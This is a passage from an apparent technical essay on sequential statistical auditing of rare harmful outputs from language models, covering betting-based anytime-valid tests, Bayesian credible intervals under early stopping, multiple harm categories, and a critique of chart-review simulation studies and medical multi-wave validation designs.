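This protection requires many more labels. In the invented pool, an interval of plus or minus 0.1 percentage point takes 9,560 random labels at a fixed sample size, while a Lai band of the same width takes about 53,000. If the audit finds no harmful outputs, the condition becomes (k + 1)(1 − p)ᵏ ≤ α, and showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 12,400 labels instead of 2,995.

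Much of this extra labelling comes from spreading the dollar evenly across rates, not from the freedom to stop. Only a thousandth of the dollar goes on rates below 0.1%, and clean labels soon wipe out most of what is bet on higher rates. After 1,000 clean labels, the wealth against 0.1% has fallen to about 0.3 cents, and it can recover only through the small part bet on low rates.

In *Optimal Priors for Betting Tests with Bounded Payoffs*, Orabona (2026) proves that spreading the dollar evenly, which for yes-or-no labels is the same as Lai's spread, can need arbitrarily many times more observations than concentrating it near the tested value. His result concerns true rates that move closer to the tested value as the permitted error shrinks to zero, so it gives no figure for an audit at 5%. But an auditor of rare harm knows roughly where the rate should lie and can bet accordingly.

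### Bets for rare harm

The boldest bet against a rate of 0.1% sets *q* to zero, which assumes that harm never occurs. Each clean label multiplies the wealth by 1/0.999, so it reaches 20 after 2,995 clean labels. This is the rule of three again, so checking after every label requires no extra labels as long as all of them are clean. But the first harmful output multiplies the wealth by zero, and no number of clean labels can restore it. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm" and insist on avoiding it.

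A more cautious auditor could bet on a rate of 0.02%. Each clean label then multiplies the wealth by 0.9998/0.999, or about 1.0008, and clearance takes 3,743 clean labels. A harmful output divides the wealth by five, and making up that loss takes about 2,011 more clean labels. The auditor could instead spread the dollar evenly over only the rates between 0 and 0.1%. The table gives the number of labels needed to clear the limit.

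| Harmful outputs found | Fixed sample size | Bet on zero harm | Bet on 0.02% | Bet spread over 0–0.1% | Lai's band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 2,995 | 3,743 | 4,510 | 12,400 |
| 1 | 4,740 | never | 5,750 | 6,850 | 15,360 |
| 2 | 6,290 | never | 7,770 | 8,850 | 17,850 |
| 3 | 7,750 | never | 9,780 | 10,690 | 20,110 |

The fixed-size column is valid only if the auditor chose that row's sample size in advance. The other columns are valid for any stopping time. They also protect against false clearance when the true rate is above 0.1%, because a bet on low rates then does even worse.

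An audit that bets on a single rate may never clear a pool whose true rate is below the limit. If the true rate is 0.05%, half the limit, the gains from clean labels and the losses from harmful ones almost exactly cancel for a bet on 0.02%, so the wealth has no tendency to grow. A bet on 0.05% would clear this pool after about 19,500 labels on average. An auditor who is unsure which rate to bet on could put a third of the dollar on each of 0%, 0.02% and 0.05%. An audit that found no harmful outputs would then end after about 3,590 labels, and a pool at 0.05% would need at most 27,000 on average.

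Sequential stopping can also save labels. Suppose the limit is 0.5% for the invented pool, where the rate is 0.2495%. A fixed sample needs about 6,280 labels to clear the pool in 95% of audits. An auditor who bets on a rate of 0.2% and stops when the wealth reaches 20 will clear it after 4,180 labels on average. Some audits will take far longer, but in others the auditor can stop after one or two thousand labels because they happen to be mostly clean.

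### Threshold, width and futility

In the examples above, labelling stops when the evidence indicates that the rate is below a limit. Hahn and colleagues also consider stopping when the interval is narrow enough, and stopping for futility, when success has become unlikely.

A width rule suits an auditor who wants an estimate and has no limit in mind. It is especially risky with ordinary intervals when harm is rare, because a first batch with no harmful outputs gives a width of zero, and the auditor stops with an estimate of 0%. *CELEUS* (2026), a method for evaluating language models that stops at a target width, uses betting to avoid this kind of failure. It needed 54% to 62% fewer evaluated samples than the comparison methods, partly because it also uses predictions for the unevaluated samples.

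The target width has to suit the rate being estimated. Hahn and colleagues use a target of 0.05 for a PPV of 80%, where it is reasonably precise. In the invented pool, Lai's band would meet that target after 158 labels if all were clean, which has a probability of about two-thirds. The band's upper end would then be 5%, 20 times the true rate.

Stopping for futility is safer, because an auditor who gives up does not clear anything. In simulated comparisons of two groups, *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* found that stopping early only for futility pushed false positives below the intended 5%, but also left real differences undetected much more often than planned. An auditor who abandons a pool should not restart the test from scratch with new labels, because a second attempt adds another 5% risk of false clearance.

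Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, combines a threshold with a futility rule. The auditor chooses two rates, say 0.1% and 0.02%, and tracks the ratio of the likelihood at 0.02% to the likelihood at 0.1%. The auditor rejects 0.1% and clears the pool if the ratio reaches 20, or rejects 0.02% and gives up if it falls to 1/20. By Ville's inequality, applied once in each direction, a pool at 0.1% passes at most 5% of the time and a pool at 0.02% fails at most 5% of the time. In the invented pool, the auditor would give up after 930 to 1,430 labels on average.

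The test is slowest when the true rate lies between the two named rates. At 0.05% it would take between 7,000 and 10,600 labels on average, and would clear the pool only a little more than half the time. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests that this weakness may explain why clinical trials have rarely used the test. The test does eventually stop in such cases, because the ratio reaches one of its two stopping limits, so the paper's statement that it would continue forever is too strong.

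To show that the pool is above the 0.1% limit, an auditor needs a separate bet on a rate above that limit, because rejecting 0.02% does not prove it. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) allows three outcomes for a model's error rate on a given question: certified as below the limit, shown to be above it, or undecided when the samples run out. Both verdicts can use the full 5% here, since only one of them can be false.

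The bound Mohandas uses is poorly suited to rare harm, though. It is a Hoeffding-type bound, which allows for the largest variance a yes-or-no label can have, that of a 50% rate. Clearing a limit of 0.1% at 95% confidence would therefore take about 3.4 million clean labels, more than three times the size of the invented pool. Before labelling anything, an auditor who picks an anytime-valid method from a software package should check how many clean labels it needs to clear the limit.

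These label counts are all for simple random samples. Unequal labelling probabilities, as under Neyman allocation, require a different bet, described in a later section. Bayesian credible intervals also allow early stopping but give a different guarantee, which the next section covers.

### Several categories of harm

An anytime-valid test allows the auditor to check the results repeatedly without inflating that test's error rate, but it does not correct for running several tests. Suppose an audit covers ten categories of harm, such as weapons, self-harm and fraud, each with its own limit and its own test at 5%. If every category's true rate is exactly at its limit, the chance of falsely clearing at least one can reach about 40%, even if the auditor checks the results only once.

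The standard remedy is to divide the error budget among the categories. With ten categories, each test gets 0.5% instead of 5%, so the gambler has to reach 200 dollars instead of 20. For a clean audit against a limit of 0.1%, the bet on 0.02% then takes about 6,620 labels instead of 3,743, and Lai's band goes from 12,400 to 14,900. A reviewer can usually judge an output for all ten categories in one reading, so the auditor does not need ten separate samples. The shares can be unequal as long as they add up to 5%.

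Ludbrook contrasts the two corrections. Ten independent comparisons require a significance level of about 0.5% each, while ten looks at the same accumulating data require only 1.1%. Repeated looks need a smaller correction because most of the data at each look were also in the previous one, whereas each new category adds a separate chance of error.

The auditor has to divide the budget if the report will list which categories passed, because any of the entries could be wrong. If the report will claim only that all ten rates are below their limits, each test can keep the full 5%. If that claim is false, at least one category is over its limit, and the auditor can make the claim only by clearing that category by mistake, which happens at most 5% of the time. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *CITE*, use one to certify that a chosen answer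 is the one a language model gives most often, which requires it to beat every other answer. They prove a bound on the number of samples, and the growth of that bound does not depend on how many different answers there are. The disadvantage for an auditor is that one category that is hard to clear can hold up the whole claim.

A simpler option is to merge the categories. Mohandas counts an output as a violation if it breaks any of several rules, which leaves one rate and one test. The auditor then learns nothing about individual categories, and can miss a rare but very serious harm when a mild one is common. For trials with several outcome measures, such as survival and tumour shrinkage, Pocock advises naming one as primary and treating the others as an informal check. That is harder to defend in a safety audit, where a failure in any category may matter.

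Other combined claims need the same care. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) tests whether an update made a model better, worse or neither, within a tolerance. A wrong decision means rejecting one of two true hypotheses, so each test rejects only once its wealth reaches 40.

*CELEUS* divides the allowed error probability between two sources of error: labelling only part of the pool, and the pool being only a sample of what users will ask. It uses another Hoeffding bound for the second. With half of the allowed 5% and a pool of a million outputs, this bound adds about 0.15 percentage points to each side of the interval, even if the pool is a random sample of future use. That margin alone is larger than a limit of 0.1%, so an auditor who wants to show that the harm rate is below such a limit would need a bound that tightens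 when the rate is low.

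## Bayesian credible intervals: what they promise when labelling stops early

A Bayesian auditor assigns probabilities to the possible values of the harmful-output rate. The distribution before any labels arrive is the prior, and combining it with the labels gives the posterior. A 95% credible interval is a range that holds 95% of the posterior probability, usually with 2.5% left out at each end.

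The calculation is short if the prior is a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), whose density is proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹. The likelihood of *s* harmful outputs among *k* labels is proportional to pˢ(1 − p)ᵏ⁻ˢ. Multiplying the two just adds the exponents, so the posterior is

Beta(a + s, b + k − s).

The prior therefore works like a + b extra labels, *a* of them harmful, and the posterior mean is (a + s)/(a + b + k). Hahn and colleagues use the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), which makes all rates equally likely.

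After 1,000 clean labels, the posterior is Beta(1, 1001) and the 95% credible interval has an upper limit of about 0.37%, compared with about 0.99% for Lai's band on the same labels.

Lai's band starts from the same even spread over all rates, so the prior does not explain this gap. The posterior density at a rate *p* is (k + 1) × b(k, p, s), which is the quantity in Lai's formula. The band keeps every rate whose density is still above 0.05, a twentieth of what it was before labelling. The credible interval is much less cautious because it keeps only the middle 95% of the posterior probability. After 1,000 clean labels, Lai's band holds 99.995% of that probability.

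The anytime-valid interval is wider than the credible interval, but its guarantee holds whatever the true rate is. The credible interval contains the rate with a stated probability, given these labels and this prior. It does not guarantee how often such intervals miss when the rate has a particular value.

### Does the stopping rule matter?

Suppose one auditor plans 4,740 labels and finds one harmful output. Another plans 2,995, finds one harmful output, and continues to 4,740 without finding a second. Both sets of labels have the likelihood p(1 − p)⁴⁷³⁹. The second auditor's decision to continue depended only on labels already seen, so it adds no factor involving *p*. With a uniform prior, both auditors get the posterior Beta(2, 4740).

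Statisticians call this the stopping rule principle. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch (2026) relies on it to justify stopping language-model evaluations early. Hahn and colleagues also state that the Bayesian interval needs no "alpha spending", which means dividing the permitted error among several looks at the data.

In the opposing argument, the pool's true rate is exactly 0.1%. With a uniform prior and *s* harmful outputs among *k* labels, the posterior probability that the rate is above 0.1% equals the chance of finding *s* or fewer harmful outputs among *k* + 1 labels when the rate is 0.1%. An auditor who requires a 95% posterior probability that the rate is at most 0.1% can therefore clear the pool after 2,994 clean labels, one fewer than with the ordinary upper bound. Both methods have the same risk of false clearance, which is 5% with one chance to clear the pool and 10.8% with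 four.

Both arguments are correct. If the true rates of a large number of pools follow the prior exactly, and the auditor clears pools only at 95% posterior probability, at most 5% of the cleared pools will be above the limit, whatever the stopping rule. This is an average over the prior, so the many pools far below the limit, which the auditor clears often and correctly, offset the higher error rate among pools at or just above it. The 10.8% is the chance of clearing a pool at one fixed rate, and the average doesn't limit it.

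The psychologist Jeffrey Rouder used simulations to argue that optional stopping is no problem for Bayesians. In each run he drew the true effect from the prior, then collected data until the posterior odds reached 10 to 1 or the sample reached 25. The odds stayed calibrated, so results with odds of 3.5 to 1 were right 3.5 times as often as they were wrong. In reply, *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2017) repeated the exercise with a commonly used default prior, but held the true effect at a fixed, plausible value. The odds were then slightly off with a fixed sample size and substantially overstated with early stopping.

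Rouder replies that such criticism judges Bayesian statistics by frequentist standards. De Heide and Grünwald accept his result for anyone who really believes their prior, and they propose testing that belief by asking whether the person would bet on it. The default prior in their simulation would give a new fertiliser more than a one in twenty chance of making corn six metres taller. Hardly anyone would take that bet, and an average over such a prior is of little use for judging the cases a researcher will actually meet.

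They also point out that a Bayes factor, the ratio of how well two hypotheses predict the data, does keep its error rate under optional stopping when it tests against a single fixed value. The gambler's wealth in the previous section is a Bayes factor of this kind. A Bayesian auditor can therefore have protection at the limit by reporting the Bayes factor against the limit along with the posterior.

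### Protection for the pool at hand

Election officials face the same choice when they check paper ballots at random until they are confident that the reported winner won. *Bayesian Tabulation Audits* (2018) uses the term "Bayesian risk limit" to distinguish the averaged error from the usual one. *Risk-Limiting Bayesian Polling Audits for Two Candidate Elections* (2019) explains that the posterior probability of a wrong result is a weighted average of risks, so the true risk in a close election may be larger.

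The remedy is a stricter threshold. *A Unified Evaluation of Two-Candidate Ballot-Polling Election Auditing Methods* (2020) proves that for any prior, some threshold brings the worst-case risk in a two-candidate election down to the chosen limit. An auditor who allows four chances to clear a pool at 0.1% can keep the total risk of false clearance to 5% by requiring a posterior probability of about 97.8% instead of 95%, but the earliest clearance then takes about 3,820 clean labels.

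Lee (2024), in *Using Bayesian statistics in confirmatory clinical trials in the regulatory setting*, reports that medical regulators often recommend Bayesian designs whose frequentist error rates stay at the usual levels in all realistic scenarios. The case for controlling these error rates is at least as strong in a safety audit, because a clearance concerns one particular pool, and the developer, the auditor and the public may have very different priors about it.

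### Priors for rare harm

The uniform prior gives a rate below 1% only a 1% probability, even though it looks neutral. If the auditor of the invented pool uses it for the unflagged outputs and all 100 labels are clean, the posterior mean is 1/102, or 0.98%. Nearly all of that estimate comes from the prior, which is equivalent to having already seen one harmful output and one clean one. Since unflagged outputs make up 99% of the pool, they add 0.97 percentage points to the estimated total rate, which is about four times the true total rate and twenty times their true contribution.

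Jeffreys' prior, Beta(½, ½), is another common default and is equivalent to the half pseudo-counts used earlier for allocation. It only halves the problem. De Heide and Grünwald add that its definition depends on the stopping rule. It is Beta(½, ½) for a fixed sample size, but for some other rules it does not integrate to a finite value. The stopping rule principle does not help here, because it assumes that the prior is the same whatever the stopping rule.

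A prior suited to rare harm puts most of its weight on low rates. If an audit of the previous model suggested a rate of about 0.1% among unflagged outputs, the auditor might choose Beta(½, 500), which has that mean but still allows for rates several times higher. The table compares this prior with the two defaults and with an optimistic prior centred on 0.01%. The figures are the percentage points that unflagged outputs contribute to the total rate, and the true value is 0.0495.

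| Prior for unflagged outputs | Estimate, 100 clean labels | Estimate, 2,220 clean labels | Upper end of 95% interval, 2,220 clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.97 | 0.045 | 0.164 |
| Beta(½, ½) | 0.49 | 0.022 | 0.112 |
| Beta(½, 500) | 0.082 | 0.018 | 0.091 |
| Beta(½, 5000) | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.034 |

After 100 labels, the estimates differ by a factor of 100, so an auditor who reported any one of them would mostly be reporting the prior. After 2,220 labels, they still differ by a factor of more than six, and the interval from the optimistic prior excludes the true rate. The simplest sensitivity test is to recompute the result under several priors, as here. If the verdict changes, the labels are not enough to determine it.

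A second test checks the error rate. Lee distinguishes the fitting prior, which the analyst uses to interpret the data, from the sampling prior, which generates simulated data. An auditor can fix the sampling prior at a single value, the limit, then simulate 10,000 or more audits with the planned stopping rule and count how many end in clearance. Hagar, Golchi and Klein (2025), in *Group Sequential Design with Posterior and Posterior Predictive Probabilities*, call this use of fixed values the conditional approach. In their predictive approach, the true value varies.

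Suppose an auditor randomly samples a whole pool, uses a Beta(½, 500) prior, and clears the pool once there is a 95% probability that its rate is below 0.1%. This takes about 1,420 labels if all are clean, less than half of what the uniform prior requires. But a pool with a rate of exactly 0.1% would produce 1,420 clean labels 24% of the time. With the optimistic prior instead, the auditor could clear the pool without labelling anything, because that prior already gives a 99.8% probability that the rate is below the limit. An informative prior can save many labels, but the saving is only as trustworthy as the earlier evidence behind the prior.

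### Combining the strata

With separate posteriors for flagged and unflagged outputs, the auditor can simulate the harmful-output rate for the whole pool. The auditor draws one rate at random from each posterior, multiplies each by its stratum's share of the pool, and adds the results. After many thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of these sums is the 95% credible interval for the pool. Adding up the weighted ends of the separate intervals gives too wide a range, because both rates are unlikely to be at their extremes together.

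Credible intervals help with a problem from the section on Neyman allocation. In that example, 80 of the 400 flagged outputs that were labelled were harmful, as were none of the 2,220 unflagged ones. The usual interval, 0.2% plus or minus 0.04 percentage points, missed the true rate. With uniform priors, the credible interval runs from about 0.18% to 0.37%. It is wider because finding no harmful outputs among 2,220 unflagged ones still leaves the unflagged rate uncertain.

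The stopping rule principle also covers decisions about where to put the next label, so an auditor who moves labels between strata as results come in can use the same formula. But a bad split can still do harm. If a pilot of 100 unflagged outputs finds no harmful ones and the auditor then stops labelling that stratum, its estimated contribution to the overall rate stays at 0.97 percentage points under the uniform prior.

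### Early stopping in a cancer study

In *Application of the Adaptive Validation Substudy Design to Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, Collin, Riis and colleagues (2020) tried early stopping with beta posteriors on data from 355 Danish patients. Active follow-up had found 63 recurrences, and an algorithm based on registry data had flagged 70 patients. They replayed the validation in time order, as if the results were still coming in. In one version, each round added ten flagged patients and ten randomly chosen unflagged ones.

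Validation could stop for success once the 95% credible intervals for the PPV and the negative predictive value (the share of unflagged patients who had no recurrence) both lay above 0.80 and were narrower than 0.15. It could also stop for futility if the upper end of either interval fell below 0.80. Validation met the success criteria after 120 patients, 66% fewer than the full 355, with a PPV of 0.90 (95% credible interval 0.82 to 0.96).

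Almost all the reviews that early stopping avoided were of unflagged patients. Of the first 120 patients, 60 were flagged, out of 70 in the whole study, so stopping avoided only ten of the reviews that bear on the PPV. With those ten included, the complete data gave a PPV of 0.86, with an interval from 0.75 to 0.93, which would have failed the test that the study passed after 120 patients. Collin and colleagues report that most of the misclassified patients came from the last period of follow-up, perhaps because active follow-up had lost some patients before it could record their recurrence. An auditor who labels logged conversations in date order could miss a late change in the same way. Drawing the conversations at random from the whole pool prevents this.

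The researchers concede that they used their knowledge of the complete data to choose their stopping point. Their criteria would also be far too loose for rare harm. In the invented pool, labelling 22 unflagged outputs and finding no harm would satisfy both criteria for that group, but the rate of missed harm would still be almost unknown. *Sampling Validation Data to Achieve a Planned Precision of the Bias-Adjusted Estimate*, by Collin, MacLehose and colleagues, describes a later design that bases the stopping decision on the final estimate after correction for the algorithm's errors. An auditor using this design would watch the interval for the harmful-output rate itself.

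### Early stopping in language-model evaluations

In August 2026, Pilditch of the UK AI Security Institute published optstop, a software package that applies a width rule to language-model evaluations. These evaluations often run each test item several times. Optstop stops running an item, or a whole group of items, once its credible interval is narrow enough, and it can also stop when the interval is no longer narrowing noticeably. For yes-or-no scores, it uses a hierarchical model, which treats the items' success rates as draws from a common distribution.

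Pilditch tested the package in nine settings, covering three types of score at low, middle and high performance. Each setting had about 200 items and ten planned runs per item. He completed all the runs and recorded where the rule would have stopped, with 97% intervals and a target width of 5 percentage points. The rule would have saved between 57% and 97% of the runs, or 59% to 84% with yes-or-no scores. The average score changed by 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. These are savings in model runs, many of them repeats of the same item, so they do not translate into savings in human labels for an auditor who labels each output once.

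Pilditch assumes that observations within a group are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, and that items come in random order. He warns that the stopping decisions may be invalid if items are chosen adaptively or the model changes during the test. He also notes that the stopping rule principle covers the package's group-level intervals but does not strictly cover its item-level intervals, whose prior depends on the data.

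In separate simulations with a fixed number of runs, the model's 94% intervals contained the true rate only about 80% of the time. Pilditch attributes this to limited samples, variation between items and the indirect way the model estimates the population average. The arithmetic suggests a more specific cause. The interval describes the average rate of the items tested, but the simulations compared it with the average of the population they came from. With the settings used, the choice of items adds as much variance as the runs, so an interval that omits this variance should contain the population average about 82% of the time. An auditor can't omit it, because most outputs in a pool are never labelled.

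The stopping rule can also perform poorly when rates are low. In a test with synthetic data and a true rate of 0.65%, the basic rule stopped after 120 runs with an estimate of 2.7%. A safeguard that multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target delayed stopping until 910 runs, and the estimate fell to 0.8%. Pilditch applied the safeguard to estimated rates below 10% in this test. The package's default threshold is 1%, so an early estimate of 2.7% might not trigger it.

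The standard model would not work for harm as rare as in the invented pool. By default, its prior puts about 95% of the probability on rates between 5% and 95%. The user can change the prior, but the model also keeps every item's rate above roughly 0.25% for numerical stability. The invented pool's true rate is almost exactly at this floor. Because of the floor, no number of clean labels could show that a pool's rate was below 0.1%.

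## What the chart-review simulations found

Hahn and colleagues combine the three methods in one procedure and test it by simulation. Reviewers read charts in batches of 100. After each batch, a program estimates the PPV, reweights the sample to match the patient population, and computes either Lai's band or a 95% credible interval. The review stops for success once the whole interval lies above a threshold, and for futility once it lies below. Otherwise, a sampling rule picks the next 100 charts. Hahn and colleagues compare four rules: random sampling, equal sampling across strata, proportional sampling across strata, and Neyman allocation in waves.

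The data are frailty scores for 6,936 people with liver disease enrolled in Medicare, the US public insurance for older people. The scores run from 0 to 0.5, and five ranges of equal width serve as the strata. The scores are real, but the program generates the reviewers' verdicts at random, so Hahn and colleagues can set the true PPV. In the simplest setting, every patient has the same chance of being a true case, whatever their frailty. The table gives the average number of batches over 100 runs, with a threshold of 0.75.

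| Sampling rule | PPV 0.7, Lai's band | PPV 0.7, credible interval | PPV 0.8, Lai's band | PPV 0.8, credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10.1 | 3.8 | 8.9 | 3.5 |
| Equal | 9.4 | 4.2 | 9.5 | 3.9 |
| Proportional | 11.0 | 3.3 | 8.9 | 3.5 |
| Neyman | 10.7 | 3.6 | 10.0 | 3.6 |

At a PPV of 0.8, random sampling took about 890 charts with Lai's band and 350 with credible intervals. At a PPV of 0.4, which is far from the threshold, every run stopped after the first batch. Hahn and colleagues conclude that credible intervals are tighter and that random sampling often performs about as well as Neyman allocation. These runs support both conclusions, but the simulations were a poor test of either method.

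### Why Neyman allocation could not win

In the simplest setting, all five strata have the same standard deviation, so even a perfect Neyman allocation would be identical to proportional sampling and have no advantage over random sampling. In other settings, Hahn and colleagues let the PPV differ between strata, but the possible gain was often still small. For example, if five equally large strata had PPVs spaced evenly from 0.73 to 0.87, perfect Neyman allocation would need about 2% fewer charts than random sampling, compared with 73% fewer labels in the invented pool.

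The program also had no usable estimate of the spread, because Hahn and colleagues used the median absolute deviation, which is almost always zero for yes-or-no verdicts. When it is zero in every stratum, the allocation formula divides zero by zero. The manual for their software package, chartreview, lists this measure as the default and the standard deviation as an option, but gives no rule for splitting a batch when every estimate is zero. The allocation as described could not respond to differences in variance, so the runs labelled "Neyman" did not really test Neyman allocation.

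A better estimate of the spread would have made little difference, because the program calculates both Lai's band and the credible interval from only two numbers, the charts read and the cases confirmed. Neyman allocation lowers the variance of a stratified estimate, but an interval calculated from those two counts alone has the same width whichever strata the charts came from. At a PPV of 0.8, Lai's band takes roughly 800 charts to shrink to plus or minus 5 percentage points under any rule. When Hahn and colleagues stopped at a fixed width instead, all four rules performed similarly, as expected.

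Random variation explains the remaining differences in the table. In one run that Hahn and colleagues plot, Neyman allocation stopped first. Over 100 runs with Lai's band at the same PPV of 0.8, it was the slowest on average, at 10.0 batches, but the confidence interval for that average overlaps the one for random sampling.

### Raking, and intervals built for plain counts

The reweighting step is called raking. *Generalizability of anti–SARS-CoV-2 seroprevalence estimates to the Montréal pediatric population* describes it as adjusting the weights for one characteristic after another until the sample matches the population on all of them.

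Suppose 80% of the outputs in a pool are in English and 30% come from long conversations, but each group makes up half of the labelled sample. Raking first weights English outputs by 1.6 and the others by 0.4. It then adjusts the weights to correct the share from long conversations, which may disturb the share in English. It alternates between the two corrections until both shares match the pool. The auditor needs to know only the pool's total for each characteristic, not for every combination. Hahn and colleagues had only one characteristic, frailty, so raking weighted each stratum by its share of patients.

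Both intervals require counts, however, and weighting produces a share. Hahn and colleagues don't explain in their article how they get counts from the weighted share, but their manual offers a choice of resampling methods and describes the output as a resampled dataset for each wave. The program therefore appears to resample the verdicts according to their weights, copying some and dropping others, and then count each entry as a separate review.

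An interval computed this way can be too narrow. Suppose two strata hold 10% and 90% of the patients, both have a PPV of 0.8, and reviewers read 500 charts from each. After reweighting, the 1,000 charts give only as much information as about 610 charts drawn at random from all patients, so an interval that uses 1,000 as the sample size is about a fifth too narrow.

An interval that ignores the stratification can also be too wide. With 1,945 labels from each stratum of the invented pool, the stratified estimate has a margin of plus or minus 0.10 percentage points. Treating the same 3,890 labels as a simple random sample widens the margin to 0.16 points, so the auditor loses the benefit of stratifying.

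Raking also undermines the guarantee behind Lai's band. The guarantee holds only if each new label is a random draw and past results stay fixed, but resampling can change the counts for charts reviewers have already read. Raking does the least harm with random sampling, because the sample already resembles the population and the weights stay close to one.

### Runs that stopped for the wrong reason

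Hahn and colleagues also varied how much the PPV differed between strata, keeping the overall PPV at 0.8 and the threshold at 0.75. When the standard deviation of the PPV across strata was 0.15 or 0.20, about 30% of runs stopped for futility under most combinations of sampling rule and interval, although nearly every run should have ended in success.

They attribute this to greater variability between runs. That can't explain the result for random sampling, because each patient drawn has an 80% chance of being a true case however the cases are spread over the strata. Lai's band would exclude a true PPV of 0.8 in at most 5% of runs. With credible intervals and batches of 100, the chance of stopping for futility would be about one in a thousand.

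At a standard deviation of 0.10, up to a fifth of runs with Lai's band ended without a verdict. This is another sign that something went wrong, because if reviewers read all 6,936 charts and found a PPV of 0.8, the band would run from about 0.78 to 0.82, well clear of the threshold.

One possible cause is that the program set the average of the five strata's PPVs to 0.8 without weighting them by size. For example, PPVs of 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.95 and 0.95 average 0.80. But if the first two strata each held 35% of patients and the other three each held 10%, the PPV over all patients would be 0.725, and stopping for futility would be correct.

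This would fit the odd result that equal sampling with credible intervals, which gives every stratum the same influence and stops early, produced no futility stops at these settings. But Hahn and colleagues state that they matched the overall PPV, and raking should have given equal sampling the same answer as the other rules. An error in the raking or resampling is also possible, although with random sampling these steps should have changed little. The published results don't settle the matter, but printing the overall PPV of each simulated dataset would be a simple check.

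### No test at the threshold

The simulations provide little evidence about wrong verdicts, because none sets the PPV at the threshold of 0.75, where wrong verdicts are most likely. The closest values tested are 0.7 and 0.8.

An experiment in the appendix uses two thresholds, for example 0.75 and 0.85 around a PPV of 0.8. The review stops for success once the interval lies above 0.75, or for futility once it lies below 0.85. About half the runs ended each way, but neither result could be wrong because a PPV of 0.8 is both above 0.75 and below 0.85.

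The simulations therefore showed that credible intervals stop early, but not how often stopping early leads to a wrong decision. The figures for repeated looks in the section on sequential stopping give a rough estimate. If the PPV were exactly 0.75, a 95% credible interval would exclude that value at some point within 20 batches in about 25% of reviews. About half of those errors would be false passes, or roughly one review in eight. Lai's band limits errors in both directions to 5% in total, which is why it needed 890 charts instead of 350.

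### Forecasting the remaining work

Hahn and colleagues also try to predict how many more batches a review will need. After each batch, the program treats the rate observed so far as the true rate and simulates further batches until the interval meets the stopping rule. It repeats this simulation many times. In the run they show, the review stopped near batch 60, by which point reviewers would have read most of the 6,936 charts. The forecasts followed the trend but were too low by a factor of 2 to 4 on average. An auditor who used a similar method and got a forecast of 500 more labels might need 1,000 to 2,000.

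### The procedure on real charts

Wang, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *A chart review process aided by natural language processing*, applied a version of the procedure to real patients. Their algorithm searched the insurance claims of 62,129 adults with obesity for signs of intentional self-harm. Each batch had five flagged patients and five unflagged patients whose medical notes contained a term related to self-harm or suicide. The researchers chose this equal split because they had found in parallel work that it was a good balance between simplicity and efficiency.

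The review met the futility rule after 120 of 530 charts, with a PPV of 0.60 and a credible interval from 0.47 to 0.72, below the threshold of 0.75. Reviewers then read the remaining charts as a check and found a PPV of 0.63, which confirmed the early verdict. Wang and colleagues expect early stopping to save fewer chart reviews when an algorithm's PPV is closer to the threshold. Software that highlighted relevant words in the notes also cut the median review time from 11.4 to 6.0 minutes in a comparison on the same charts.

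Early stopping left the sensitivity almost unknown. After 120 charts, the estimate was 0.93, with an interval from 0.21 to 0.94. After all 530, it was 0.82. Most of that drop comes from a single missed case among the 265 unflagged charts. Because reviewers sampled those charts from 14,260 patients, this one case represents about 54 missed cases. An auditor who stops once the PPV is clear faces the same problem with the outputs the judge did not flag.

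Wang and colleagues also assumed that 47,308 patients with no sign of self-harm in either claims or notes were true negatives, so reviewers read none of their charts. This assumption is risky, as state death records listed 23 suicides that neither source had indicated. An auditor who skips every output without a suspicious keyword has no comparable outside record for finding harmful outputs that the keywords missed.

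### Multi-wave designs with a different aim

Other medical researchers have shown large gains from choosing records in waves, but usually for estimating a regression coefficient, which measures how strongly an outcome is associated with, say, a treatment. The records that most affect the coefficient are the most useful for this, but they may contribute little to an overall rate.

*Optimal multiwave validation of secondary use data with outcome and exposure misclassification* (Lotspeich, Amorim and colleagues, 2023) estimates an odds ratio, a common measure of association, when the database contains errors in both the outcome and the exposure. No simple formula gives the best allocation, so a computer searches for it, trying coarse splits first and then finer ones around the best candidate. The search requires the error rates, which are unknown at the start, so reviewers first label half the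 sample, split equally across strata, and the program uses the results to allocate the other half.

In simulations with 400 validated records out of 10,000, this two-wave design was up to 83% more efficient than simple random sampling, and up to 43% more efficient than an equal split across strata defined by both variables. Adding a third wave didn't improve efficiency further. Lotspeich and colleagues also tested the design on data from an HIV clinic that had validated all its records. With 200 validated records out of 2,012, the variance was 86% smaller than under simple random sampling but only 14% smaller than under the equal split. Most of the benefit came from sampling the rare groups heavily, which an equal split already does.

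Shepherd, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Multiwave validation sampling for error‐prone electronic health records*, used Neyman allocation in a real study of whether weight gain in pregnancy is associated with obesity in the child. Shepherd (2023), in *Multi-Wave Validation Sampling to Improve Estimates Derived from Electronic Health Record Data*, reports that a research nurse validated 996 of 10,335 mother-child pairs. The allocation formula was the usual one, except that σ was the standard deviation of each record's influence on the coefficient. When the target is a rate, an output's influence is its label minus the rate, so the formula reduces to ordinary Neyman allocation.

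The researchers avoided a blind pilot by calculating the first allocation from the unvalidated data. After the first wave, they recalculated it, closed nine strata that already had enough records, and split four others. An auditor could similarly base a first allocation on the judge, but would need its scores as probabilities. If the judge gives only a yes or no and its flags define the strata, its verdicts do not vary within a stratum, so the estimated spread would be zero.

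The validated data gave a hazard ratio of 1.30 (95% confidence interval 1.14 to 1.48), compared with 1.24 for the unvalidated data. By the validated estimate, children whose mothers gained an extra 250 grams a week had a 30% higher risk of becoming obese at any given age. Shepherd calls it "a lot of work to come to same conclusion as naive analysis", but adds that the only way to know this is to do the work. At the HIV clinic, by contrast, validation cut the estimated five-year incidence of AIDS-related illness from 19.6% to 8.3%.

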